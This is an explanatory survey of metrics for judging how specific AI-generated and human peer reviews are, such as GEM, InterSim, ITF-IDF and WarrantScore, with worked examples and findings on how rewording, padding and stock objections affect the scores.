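Gao, Brantley and Joachims (2024), in *REVIEWER2*, turned the same idea into a formula:

specificity = similarity to human reviews of the same paper − average similarity to human reviews of other papers

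The similarity measure is BERTScore, a form of embedding similarity. A language model assigns each word in the two texts a vector that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore pairs each word with the closest word in the other text and averages how close the pairs are. Most papers have several human reviews, so the formula uses the most similar one.

Suppose the pneumonia paper has two reviews, both invented for this example. The first discusses hospitals and shared patients. Its similarity to the closest human review of the paper is 0.84, and its similarities to the closest human reviews of three other papers are 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. Its specificity is the first figure minus the average of the other three, or 0.84 − 0.79 = 0.05. The second review says that the paper is well written but needs more experiments. Its similarity is 0.81 for its own paper and 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 for the others,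 so its specificity is 0.81 − 0.80 = 0.01. The two reviews' similarities for their own paper (0.84 and 0.81) barely differ, because any two reviews have a lot of language in common. Subtracting the average removes most of the similarity that comes from this common language.

Gao and colleagues found that a small language model's reviews became more generic as they trained it to imitate human reviews. Early in training, the model could describe a paper's "differentiable data generation pipeline", but later it wrote that "the method is technically sound".

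Their explanation is that human reviewers of the same paper write about different things. A model that must imitate all of them without knowing which one to follow does best by writing what they have in common, which is mostly general remarks. When a second model first chose questions for the review to answer, specificity rose during training instead. AI reviewers that work from instructions, such as the AAAI system, may avoid this problem.

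The formula has the same weakness as the shuffle test. A review that keeps mentioning pneumonia and X-rays will resemble other reviews of the pneumonia paper, even if it contains no criticism.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this weakness is serious. The researchers replaced human reviews of 300 ICLR papers with fake reviews that a language model had written from the abstracts alone. The fakes were more similar to the papers' other human reviews than the real reviews had been, with average BERTScore rising by 0.84 standard deviations. Subtracting similarity to other papers' reviews would remove the part of this increase that comes from typical review language, but not the part that comes from the paper's topic.

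### Predicting one review from another

Xu and colleagues proposed measuring how much an AI review helps to predict a human review of the same paper. If the AI review says that patients appear in both the training set and the test set, a reader can make a better guess at what the human wrote. For one pair of reviews, the gain is:

information = log P(human review | AI review) − log P(human review)

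P(human review) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the human review with no other text as input, and P(human review | AI review) is the probability it assigns when given the AI review. The model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and the product of these is the probability of the whole review. Averaged over many papers, the gain from including the AI review estimates the *mutual information* between the two reviewers, which is how much one review reveals about the other. Xu and colleagues call their estimator GEM.

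An advantage of mutual information is that rewording or padding a review without going back to the paper cannot raise it. This is proven for the exact quantity, but GEM only estimates it. For example, a language model may predict one review from another more easily when they share a style, even if they make different points. GEM therefore first has another model summarise both reviews in a standard style.

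The precaution seems sensible, because many other measures of review quality are affected by style. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested 29 measures, not including GEM, that use a language model to grade reviews. They used 4,044 rewrites of human reviews that changed the wording but kept the content. The rewrites got significantly different scores from the originals on 23 of the 29 measures.

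### Removing what the abstract gives away

Summarising doesn't remove the topic. An AI review that only describes the pneumonia paper still makes words like "patient" and "hospital" easier to predict, and so it earns a positive score. Xu and colleagues deal with this in a second version, GEM-S, which lets the model read the abstract in both cases:

information beyond the abstract = log P(human review | AI review and abstract) − log P(human review | abstract)

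Suppose a human reviewer wrote only that the same patients appear in the training set and the test set. Here are some invented probabilities for that sentence:

| What the model has read | Without the abstract | With the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI review that restates the topic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI review that contains objection C | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

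With base-10 logarithms, each tenfold rise in probability adds one point. Without the abstract, the review that restates the topic gets 2 points and the review with objection C gets 4. With the abstract, they get 0 and 2. The abstract already includes the fact that the paper is about X-rays and patients, so a review that repeats this doesn't make the human's sentence more likely, while objection C still makes it a hundred times more likely. Including the abstract has a similar effect to using a shuffle test in which the other paper has the same abstract.

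Objection B falls in between. If the abstract mentions that all the X-rays came from one hospital, the model already predicts that somebody will ask for a second hospital, so B scores low. If the abstract leaves this out, B can score well.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on the fake reviews from abstracts, and also on human reviews that GPT-4o had reworded. A good measure should fall for the fakes and should not rise for the reworded reviews. They compared GEM with GPT-4o acting as a judge of review quality:

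| Change in score, in standard deviations | Fake review from the abstract | Reworded review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | +0.72 | +0.19 |
| GEM | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| GEM-S | −0.57 | −0.05 |

GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the fakes above reviews by people who had presumably read the paper. GEM penalised the fakes only slightly, and including the abstract made the penalty about three times as large. On a separate set of about 180 reviews of student projects, GEM-S scores correlated fairly well with an instructor's grades, at 0.48. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, so it can still be useful for judging honest reviews even though it rated the fakes too highly.

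Authors often admit limitations in the main text, and an AI reviewer can restate these just as it can restate the abstract. It can turn an admission like "our data come from a single hospital" into objection B without exercising any judgment.

AI reviewers seem to have often scored well by repeating what authors say about their own papers. When Xu and colleagues scored reviews of ICLR 2023 papers with GEM-S, several of the larger models of the time beat the average human reviewer. When they also gave the predicting model a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the authors had stated themselves, human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI reviewers had been repeating these points, which human reviewers tend to leave out. Newer models may do better, but a comparison that doesn't include such a summary could easily overrate them.

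### Limits of measuring information

GEM needs the probability of every token, which many commercial models don't provide. *PromptNCE* (2026) avoids this requirement by asking a model to state probabilities in its answer.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, return to shuffling. They show a model two texts, such as two reviews, and ask whether both are about the same source. The score is the share of real pairs the model classifies correctly, plus the share of shuffled pairs it classifies correctly, minus 1. If it gets 90% of the real pairs and 80% of the shuffled pairs right, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, while guessing gives 0. The score estimates another form of mutual information, and they propose using it to evaluate AI systems when nobody knows the right answers.

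Topic is again a problem for paper reviews. A model can easily tell that two reviews about X-rays belong together and that a review about X-rays and one about translation do not, so two reviews with no criticism in common could score close to 1. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their guarantee against gaming can fail when texts share content that isn't useful.

All of these measures also depend on what the other reviewers wrote. If the pneumonia paper's human reviewers missed the shared patients, an AI reviewer gets little or no credit for objection C, although it is the best criticism of the four. The AI reviewer also gets credit for objection D, which is mistaken, if a human reviewer made the same mistake by overlooking the confidence intervals in Table 2.

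The method also requires that the human reviews were actually written by humans. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted reviews from GPT-4o, their method might give GPT-4o the highest score. This is now a practical problem because so many ICLR reviews are flagged as AI-written or AI-edited. Researchers could use reviews from before ChatGPT, but newer models may have been trained on those reviews and could reproduce their criticisms. Xu and colleagues had planned to avoid this by updating their benchmark each year with new papers and reviews.

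## How often the same objections recur across papers

Authors who complain of boilerplate usually suspect that the reviewer tells everyone to evaluate on more datasets. The shuffle test can't show whether this is true, and authors can rarely check it themselves because most see only the reviews of their own papers. A researcher with thousands of reviews can check it by measuring how similar the reviews of different papers are, or by counting recurring phrases and sentences.

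### Similarity between whole reviews

Baumann and colleagues measured embedding similarity. An OpenAI model turned each review into a vector, and the similarity of two reviews, sim(r, r′), is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For a paper p with m reviews, they define:

IntraSim(p) = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × the sum of sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) over all pairs i < j

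Four reviews form six pairs, and the fraction is then 2/12, or one sixth, so IntraSim is just the average over the pairs. For two different papers p and q, the corresponding average is:

InterSim(p, q) = the average of sim(r, r′) over every review r of p and every review r′ of q

InterSim is the similarity between reviews of two different papers, averaged over many pairs. A reviewer that gave every paper the same review would score 1.

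Baumann and colleagues picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write one review per paper. They computed InterSim separately for each model's reviews and compared it with the InterSim of the human reviews of the same papers. They also computed it for all the real ICLR 2026 reviews, using the labels from Emi's detector.

| Comparison | AI reviews | Other reviews | Cohen's d |
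|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 60 papers | 0.646 | 0.470 | 3.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60 papers | 0.553 | 0.470 | 1.41 |
| Real ICLR reviews | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.29 |
| Real reviews of 261 to 672 words | 0.480 | 0.471 | 0.14 |
| Real reviews, weaknesses and questions only | 0.495 | 0.471 | 0.35 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. If the values follow a bell curve, a d of 3.55 means that a random pair of GPT-5.1 reviews is more alike than a random pair of human reviews about 99% of the time. For the real reviews, d is 0.29 and the figure is about 58%. No difference would give 50%.

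The simulated AI reviews were very repetitive, while the real ones were only slightly more repetitive than other reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that the difference among real reviews is highly statistically significant, but the AI reviews alone form about 126 million pairs, and with that many almost any difference would be significant. The effect appeared in all 21 research areas at the conference, although in causal reasoning the effect size (d) was only 0.02.

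The gap is probably smaller partly because the simulation compares GPT-5.1 with itself under the same instructions, whereas the real AI reviews came from an unknown mix of models and prompts. The comparison group of real reviews also includes many that people wrote with some help from AI, which would narrow the gap further.

The simulation's instructions make the reviews more similar. They list seven things to evaluate, including reproducibility and the treatment of limitations, and require bullet points under fixed headings. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that using a single prompt probably inflated the similarity. A conference that runs one system on every paper, as AAAI did, also uses one set of instructions, so its reviews may be about as repetitive as the simulated ones. Reviewers who each paste a paper into a chatbot of their choice will produce reviews closer to the real ICLR ones.

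Length seems to account for about half of the gap among real reviews. The AI-generated ones averaged 507 words and the others 424, and longer reviews have room for more of the usual topics. When Baumann and colleagues kept only reviews of 261 to 672 words, the gap fell from 0.019 to 0.009. They don't report doing the same for the simulated reviews, which averaged 1,341 words, about three times the human average. Length correlated only weakly with similarity across all their data, so it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-5.1's.

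The repetition also appears in the criticisms, not only in the summary and list of strengths, where stock phrases do little harm. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the weaknesses and questions, the gap among real reviews grew slightly. In the simulation, these sections were still 32.7% more similar across papers in GPT-5.1's reviews than in human reviews, and 22.7% more similar in Claude's.

This last check gives the strongest evidence against the AI reviewers. With summaries and strengths removed, two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.658. If human reviews of different papers stayed near 0.47, as in the full ICLR dataset, then GPT-5.1's criticisms of different papers had a similarity of about 0.62, nearly as high as that of two people's criticisms of the same paper.

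A high InterSim can't show that the criticisms were the same, because an embedding compresses subject, wording and tone into one vector. A model that writes every review in the same voice will have a high InterSim even if it never makes the same criticism twice. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores do not directly measure whether reviewers hold different views.

### Repeated phrases

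Counting phrases at least shows which words recur. Baumann and colleagues extracted phrases of roughly 6 to 25 words and calculated the share of reviews that contained each one. These were the most common:

| Reviews | Number | Most common phrase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, simulated | 60 | "if not, can you comment on" | 13.3% |
| Claude, simulated | 60 | "how does the method handle" | 21.7% |
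| ICLR, fully AI-generated | 2,000 | "this paper addresses the problem of" | 0.8% |
| ICLR, all others | 2,000 | "advances in neural information processing systems" | 0.5% |

The samples differ too much in size for a direct comparison. A phrase that occurs in only two of 60 reviews has a share of 3.3%, which is higher than the top phrase's share in either set of 2,000. The simulated reviews were also much longer. Still, a single model with a single prompt does repeat its wording. Claude's phrase appeared in 13 of the 60 reviews, and at the rate found in the real AI reviews it would have appeared in at most one.

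However, none of the four phrases is a criticism. The last is the title of the NeurIPS proceedings, which reviewers write out when they cite a paper. "How does the method handle" can begin either a generic or a specific question, and a phrase count doesn't distinguish between them. "How does the method handle noise?" could be asked about almost any paper. But "How does the method handle patients with several X-rays?" would lead the pneumonia team to their worst mistake, because those patients ended up in both the training set and the test set.

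Baumann and colleagues ran their AI reviewers on their own paper and printed the results. One question in the GPT-5.1 review opens with "Can you provide more detail", almost word for word one of the stock questions they complain about, but the rest of it applies only to their paper. It is about how they converted a rise in review scores into a 7.3-point rise in the predicted chance of acceptance. The same review includes their other stock question, about how sensitive the results are to the choice of prompt. That question identified a real weakness, though they had already admitted it in their appendix.

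Some repeated phrases come from the prompt. The second most common phrase in GPT-5.1's reviews, "honest discussion of limitations and", appeared in 11.7% of them. The prompt includes a question about whether the authors are honest about weaknesses and an instruction to reward them for being open about limitations. The phrase is also praise rather than an objection, as is one of Claude's five most common phrases.

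A few of the phrases look like template objections. "Limited analysis of failure modes and" appeared in 10% of GPT-5.1's reviews, and almost any paper could attract that complaint. Phrase counts probably miss many more template objections, because a model can word the same objection in many ways. For example, "evaluate on more datasets" and "the experiments would benefit from additional benchmarks" make much the same request but have no phrase in common.

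### Scoring how rare each sentence is

A score that compares meanings can catch reworded repetition. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, adapted one from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are typical of one document and rare in others. Their version, ITF-IDF, gives a high score to reviews whose sentences are rare:

ITF-IDF = the average over all m reviews of [ the average over the n sentences in a review of log(n / O) × log(m / R) ]

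The set contains one review for each of m papers. For each sentence, O is the number of sentences in its review that mean much the same thing, including itself, and R is the number of reviews in the set that contain such a sentence, including its own. The first factor, based on O, penalises a reviewer for repeating a point within a review, and the second, based on R, for repeating it across papers.

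Suppose a reviewer has reviewed four papers, and the review of the pneumonia paper consists of the four objections from the beginning, one sentence each. No two of them mean the same, so O is 1 for each, and log(4/1) is 1.39 with natural logarithms. The values of R are invented:

| Sentence | R | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. More datasets | 4 | 1.39 × 0 = 0 |
| B. Second hospital | 2 | 1.39 × 0.69 = 0.96 |
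| C. Shared patients | 1 | 1.39 × 1.39 = 1.92 |
| D. No confidence intervals | 2 | 1.39 × 0.69 = 0.96 |

The review's score is the average, 0.96. Objection A adds nothing to it because A appears in every review. But B and D score the same even though only B is correct, and a bizarre complaint found in no other review would score as high as C.

In practice the counts are "soft". A language model rates how similar two sentences are. A pair rated 0.7 adds 0.7 to the count, and a pair rated below 0.5 adds nothing. If another review asks for skin photographs from a second hospital, and the model rates the request 0.7 similar to objection B, then R for B is 1.7. If the rating is 0.49, B counts as unique. The score therefore depends partly on how much weight the model gives to "X-rays" and "skin". The shuffle test has the same problem with changed nouns.

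Du and colleagues applied the score to reviews of 20 papers on natural language processing (NLP). Human reviews scored 6.04, Claude Opus 4.09, Gemini 1.5 3.82 and GPT-4 3.34. These models are more than two years old. Du and colleagues quote a concern about domains with no suitable pretrained model as an example of a criticism that fits most NLP papers.

The AI reviewers' scores dropped most sharply for comments on clarity, because they praised the writing of every paper. This included the 15% of papers that the human reviewers and the senior reviewer who summarised their views had agreed were hard to follow, so the repeated praise was clearly a failure to assess the paper.

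Researchers still use ITF-IDF to measure how specific a review is to its paper. *EGTR-Review* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.47 for a system built on GPT-5.1 that looks up related research for each part of a paper, and 5.14 for a smaller model trained to imitate it. These scores can't be compared directly with the human score of 6.04 above, because m, the number of papers, is inside the logarithm and raises the highest possible score. A review of 27 unique sentences would score about 9.9 in a set of 20 papers and about 19 in a set of 329, the size of the *EGTR-Review* test set. Scores can be compared within that test set, where the smaller model scored 7.5% higher than the best of the rival systems that work through a paper in stages.

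### Which objections recur

The scores so far don't identify what the AI reviewers keep asking for. Liang and colleagues looked at this for GPT-4. Two researchers took a random sample of 500 ICLR papers and sorted the criticisms in the human and AI reviews into 11 topics. They found large differences in emphasis:

| Topic | GPT-4 compared with human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Implications of the research | 7.27 times as often |
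| Experiments on more datasets | 2.19 times as often |
| More ablation experiments | 6.71 times less often |
| Novelty | 10.69 times less often |

GPT-4 and the human reviewers read the same papers, so the papers' faults can't explain the differences between their reviews. Either GPT-4 asked for more datasets too readily or the human reviewers didn't ask often enough, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone. GPT-4 rarely commented on novelty, probably because a reviewer has to know the earlier work to say that an idea is old, and GPT-4 had no access to a search engine.

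The list is out of date in at least one respect. GPT-4 seldom asked for ablations, but Emi gives an example of an AI reviewer asking for ablations that the paper already contained.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared human reviews with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a third of which were rejected. All three models had the same instructions and no web search. The researchers computed an embedding for every weakness that a human or AI reviewer listed, used an algorithm to sort the weaknesses into 14 clusters, and named each cluster after reading its contents.

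Eleven of the clusters could come up in a review of almost any machine learning paper:

- weak comparisons with baselines
- limitations of the theory
- experiments too narrow to support broad claims
- experiments on too small a scale
- unreliable benchmarks, datasets or metrics
- unclear writing
- too little analysis of computational cost
- missing ablations
- weak statistics
- limited practical use
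- limited novelty of the method

The other three clusters are specific to particular subjects: reward design in reinforcement learning, comparisons with similar image-generation methods (diffusion and flow models), and robustness against attacks. They show again that embeddings mix a criticism's subject with its type. For example, a request for ablations in a reinforcement learning paper could be placed in either of two clusters.

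Every cluster contains criticisms from both human and AI reviewers, but the two groups differed in emphasis. The AI reviewers complained more often about missing or weak baselines, and the human reviewers more often about computational cost. Limited novelty was among the most common themes across human and AI reviews combined. Real AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 also raise novelty. One of the five phrases that Baumann and colleagues found most often in them was "rather than introducing a fundamentally new".

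Fourteen clusters are too coarse to separate a criticism that names the missing baseline from a bare request for more baselines.

### Stock objections from human reviewers

Human reviewers were known for stock objections long before ChatGPT. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main NLP conferences, lists 16 objections that its reviewers should think twice about. They include objections that the results are not surprising, that the method is too simple, that the paper has language errors, and that the authors could also do an extra experiment.

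The guidelines accept these objections only if the paper's argument depends on what the reviewer wants added, because a reviewer can say "it would be nice to add X" about most papers. If the pneumonia paper claims that its model detects pneumonia in general, the claim depends on other hospitals, so asking for a second hospital is fair. If it claims only that the model works at the authors' own hospital, a second one would be nice but isn't necessary. The guidelines are somewhat critical of a very similar objection. Reviewers often doubt whether a method tested only on, say, German will work for other languages, but the same doubt applies to every paper that tests only on English.

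*LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how often people make these objections, using 684 reviews from 2022 that almost certainly predate ChatGPT. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 passages that looked like stock objections. Three people checked 100 of them, and about 74 qualified. At that rate, the average human review contained nearly two stock objections.

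Two doctoral students with reviewing experience then labelled 500 of the passages by type. Most objections were one sentence long. Requests for extra experiments without proper justification were the most common type, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. The most common complaint from these human reviewers was much the same as the one that authors now associate with AI.

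The labels are somewhat uncertain. The students' agreement on the type of objection had a kappa of 0.31 when they had only the official guidelines, and 0.52 once they had fuller definitions and an example of each type. They also judged each passage using only the review, not the paper, so a labeled objection could still be right even though the reviewer gave no good reason for it.

Stock objections like these made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews at ACL 2023, the largest NLP conference. Some of the researchers who tried GPT-4's feedback in a study by Liang and colleagues also said that human reviewers are quite often generic.

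ACL Rolling Review now offers reviewers software that looks for such objections in their drafts. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), the tool flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews in March 2026 for faults such as vagueness, and since May it has also checked for ten of the listed objections. It can flag sentences that resemble stock objections, but it has no access to the paper, so the reviewer has to decide whether the objection is warranted.

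### When many papers have the same flaw

AI reviews pass the shuffle test easily, which seems to conflict with some of the results above. But a reviewer can pass the test under a strict matching rule by asking every team for one more dataset and naming a different one each time.

In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.1 repeated itself far more than people did, but the reviews still changed a good deal from paper to paper. A GPT-5.1 review and a Claude review of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.646 for two GPT-5.1 reviews of different papers.

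A criticism can also recur because many papers deserve it, as with objection B. After its list of stock objections, ACL Rolling Review lists faults that many NLP papers do have and asks reviewers to look out for them. One is missing information about statistical significance, such as error bars or confidence intervals.

To judge a recurring objection, one needs to know how common the flaw is. Suppose 60 papers out of 100 lack confidence intervals. A careful reviewer notices 54 of the 60 and wrongly accuses 2 of the other 40. A careless reviewer makes the same complaint about 56 papers picked at random:

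| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that receive the objection | 56 | 56 |
| Objection correct | 54 | about 34 |
| Objection mistaken | 2 | about 22 |

InterSim, phrase counts and ITF-IDF could give these two reviewers identical scores. The careless one is right more often than not because the flaw is common. The reviewers differ in how they treat the 40 papers without the flaw.

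Du and colleagues report some indirect evidence that AI reviewers raise the same objections whatever the paper is like. Such objections should miss the mark more often when the paper is good. NLP researchers went through the reviews and marked each sentence that was wrong, unsupported or unhelpful. In the AI reviews, they marked 17.7% of the sentences about accepted papers and 10.1% of those about rejected papers. In the human reviews, the pattern was reversed, at 5.3% for accepted papers and 7.4% for rejected ones. Du and colleagues conclude that the models criticised good and bad papers alike, whereas people looked harder for faults in papers they wanted to reject and sometimes exaggerated them. The AI figures come from only ten accepted and ten rejected papers, so a few unusual papers could have produced much of the difference.

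## Whether criticisms point to the text, and what happens when that is rewarded

A criticism is easier to check if the reviewer says where in the paper the problem is. If the reviewer writes that the accuracy in Table 3 is inflated, the author can look at that table, whereas a comment that the evaluation is weak leaves the author to guess what the reviewer had in mind.

An anchored criticism names or quotes the part of the paper at issue. A criticism is *substantiated* if the reviewer backs it with evidence or a reason. A criticism can have either property without the other:

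- "Table 3 is unconvincing" is anchored but not substantiated.
- "Evaluate on more datasets, because X-ray machines differ between hospitals" is substantiated but not anchored.
- Objection C is both. It names Table 3 and gives a reason to distrust it, the shared patients.

An anchored criticism can still be false, as objection D is. Some good criticisms also lack an anchor. Objections A and B, for example, are about missing experiments, which reviewers can't point to in the text. The lack of an anchor is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer read carelessly.

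### Rating comments by hand

Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) wrote guidelines in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* for rating how well a review is tied to its paper. For each question and each comment on a weakness, raters first decide whether the authors can tell which part of the paper it is about (fully, weakly or not at all). They then decide how precisely it identifies what is wrong there (specific, under-specific or not specific).

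The two judgments together give each comment a score from 1 to 5. A comment fully tied to one part of the paper and specific about the problem gets 5. A comment that is fully tied but under-specific gets 4, and one that is specific but only weakly tied gets 3. A remark that the paper's analysis is poor gets the lowest score. The review's score is the average of its comments' scores, rounded up.

A comment can get full marks without naming a table or section, as long as the authors can tell what it refers to. This is fairer to criticisms of missing experiments. Objection B would get 5 from a rater who thinks it obviously refers to the evaluation, and 3 from one who doesn't. Objections C and D would both get 5, because the guidelines cover only how clear a comment is, not whether it is true.

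Three raters applied the guidelines to 30 reviews, and their agreement on this score was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, but it is higher than the 0.16 under an older set of guidelines, where raters judged directly how vague a review was. Splitting the question into "where?" and "what?" probably helped.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also wrote a program that counts explicit references to places in the paper, such as "Fig. 2", "Sec. 5" or "line 100", and ran it on about 16,000 reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review. The average review had about 12 points (including its summary and the paper's strengths) and three explicit references, so most points in ordinary reviews don't refer to a specific place in the paper.

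### Scoring the reasons

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) measured substantiation as the share of a review's negative judgments that had no support. The study used AI to label 4,244 reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The ICLR reviews were about 6.5% more correct on average, but the two conferences didn't differ significantly in substantiation. A review's correctness therefore seems at least partly separate from whether it supports its criticisms.

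A simple count of supported judgments counts a bad reason the same as a good one. In *WarrantScore*, Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by scoring the *warrant*, the often unstated assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. In objection C, the claim is that the accuracy in Table 3 is inflated, and the evidence is that some patients appear in both sets. The warrant is that a model does better on patients it has already seen.

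For each claim that has evidence, one language model writes a warrant and a second decides whether it is acceptable, with up to three attempts. A third model then rates how plausible the warrant is on a four-point scale, which becomes a score of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A claim without evidence gets 0. The review's score is:

WarrantScore = (sum of the warrant scores / number of claims) × number of words in the review

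An older measure, SubstanScore, uses the same formula but scores every claim that has evidence as 1. Suppose a 100-word review makes four claims and gives evidence for two of them, with warrants rated 1 and 0.5. Its SubstanScore is 2/4 × 100 = 50, and its WarrantScore is 1.5/4 × 100 = 37.5.

In this procedure, a claim gets the full score of 1 if all three attempts to write an acceptable warrant fail. This rule is odd, because if a model can't connect the evidence to the claim, the evidence is probably bad.

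WarrantScore also doesn't measure whether the evidence is true. Suppose Table 2 gives confidence intervals, but a reviewer expands objection D into "the results are unreliable because Table 2 gives no confidence intervals". The claim would still score well because its warrant, that results are hard to trust without confidence intervals, is plausible.

Mori and colleagues compared several measures with human ratings, using the highest rating that each review received. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means that the measure and the raters put the reviews in the same order:

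| Measure | 50 reviews rated for substantiation | 509 reviews rated for objectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| SubstanScore | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| WarrantScore with random ratings of the warrants | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| WarrantScore | 0.82 | 0.27 |

WarrantScore beats SubstanScore on both sets, but counting words works nearly as well as WarrantScore on the first and better on the second. Replacing the warrant ratings with random numbers barely lowered the correlation on the first set, so judging the quality of the reasons added little there.

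Padding a review also raises its WarrantScore, because the formula multiplies by length. When a language model appended a summary of each review to the review, the average score rose from 105 to 175, although the summaries added no new criticism. Without the multiplication, the average rose only from 0.26 to 0.27.

### Counting tables, capitals and numbers

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, trained a language model to write criticisms and scored their specificity with a formula that needs no language model and, unlike ITF-IDF, no other reviews:

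specificity = L + 0.5 T + 0.3 Q

L is the number of references to a location in the paper, such as "Section 3" or "Figure 2". T is the number of different terms in capitals, such as "CNN", and is used as a proxy for technical vocabulary. Q is the number of numerical expressions, including percentages. The score for a set of criticisms is the average of the individual criticisms' scores.

Here is the formula applied to the four objections, and to a reworded version of D. The number in "Table 3" is counted only as part of the location:

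| Objection | L | T | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Evaluate on more datasets." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. "Test on X-rays from a second hospital." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C. "Some patients in the test set also appear in the training set, so the accuracy in Table 3 is inflated." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D. "Table 2 gives no confidence intervals." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D, reworded. "Table 2 gives no 95% CI." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

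The false objection gets the same score as the best one. When a reviewer writes "95% CI" instead of "confidence interval", the score almost doubles. A and B score the same, although only B tells the authors what to do.

The formula measures something useful, because a reviewer who writes "Table 3" instead of "the results" saves the authors time. But the score depends on a criticism's wording as well as its content.

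### What rewording does to scores

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove this problem. Amirshahi and colleagues tested 29 measures that use one on rewrites of 674 human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers, and rewording alone shifted 23 of the measures. To check that the rewrites kept the content, graduate students compared 50 of them with the originals. In 94% of their judgments, the two versions would have given an author essentially the same feedback.

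For each measure, the researchers subtracted the original review's score from the rewrite's and tested whether the typical difference was zero. With thousands of rewrites, a trivial difference could be significant, so a second test checked whether the average change was negligible, meaning smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences. Only six measures passed. These are some of the changes:

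| Measure | Scale | Average change after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0 to 5 | +0.38 |
| Actionability | 0 to 5 | +0.29 |
| Overall score | 0 to 100 | +5.6 |
| Analytical depth, compared with a human review | 1 to 10 | −1.19 |
| Share of insights that authors can act on | 0 to 1 | +0.001 |

Scores mostly rose, but they fell on the measures that compare each review with one by a human. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the judge gives a reworded review a lower score because it looks less like the human one.

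The six stable measures count or identify fairly concrete things, such as insights or criticisms, while the broad impressions of quality all changed. This result is a little shaky, because three of the six were classified differently when another model was the judge.

None of the 29 measures is called specificity, so the study doesn't directly test claims that AI reviews are more specific than human ones. But it makes such claims harder to believe when they rest on a language model's ratings. If AI reviews were reported to beat human reviews by 0.3 points out of 5 on actionability, for example, rewording the human reviews could close nearly all of that gap. A convincing comparison would first have a model reword the human reviews, so that both sets were equally polished, and then measure the remaining difference.

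### Asking human reviewers to be more specific

ICLR 2025 tested whether AI feedback could make people's reviews less vague. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built an agent for the test (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). It read each selected review together with the paper and looked for vague comments, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It could suggest changes to existing comments but not add new criticisms.

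The agent consisted of five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. Two calls each wrote a list of suggestions, the third merged the lists, the fourth removed errors and nitpicks, and the fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then rejected suggestions that only restated the reviewer's comment, among other faults. Reviewers got the feedback about an hour after submitting their reviews and could ignore it, and authors never saw it.

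The researchers randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. They selected 22,467 reviews and left 22,364 as a control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. Most of the others were already good enough, according to the agent.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the feedback because the 26.6% excludes selected reviews that the agent considered good enough. Even if nobody had revised those, the rate for all selected reviews would be about 22%, so the feedback prompted many revisions.

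The average effect on the reviews was small. Being selected for feedback made a review about 14 words longer. Reviewers who revised after getting feedback added about 80 words, but most didn't revise. Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, by a language model's count.

Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These 100 came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore applies to reviewers who took most of the advice, which was uncommon. Length may also have swayed the raters. Mori and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which padding reviews with redundant text raised experts' ratings of them.

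Author replies were also 6% longer in the feedback group, and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. Acceptance rates didn't change significantly.

Some of the revisions that Thakkar and colleagues present as successes are not clearly better criticisms. One reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed out that Table 3 seemed to have results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. That question is more specific, but the reviewer may simply have made a new request after learning that the paper had already met the first.

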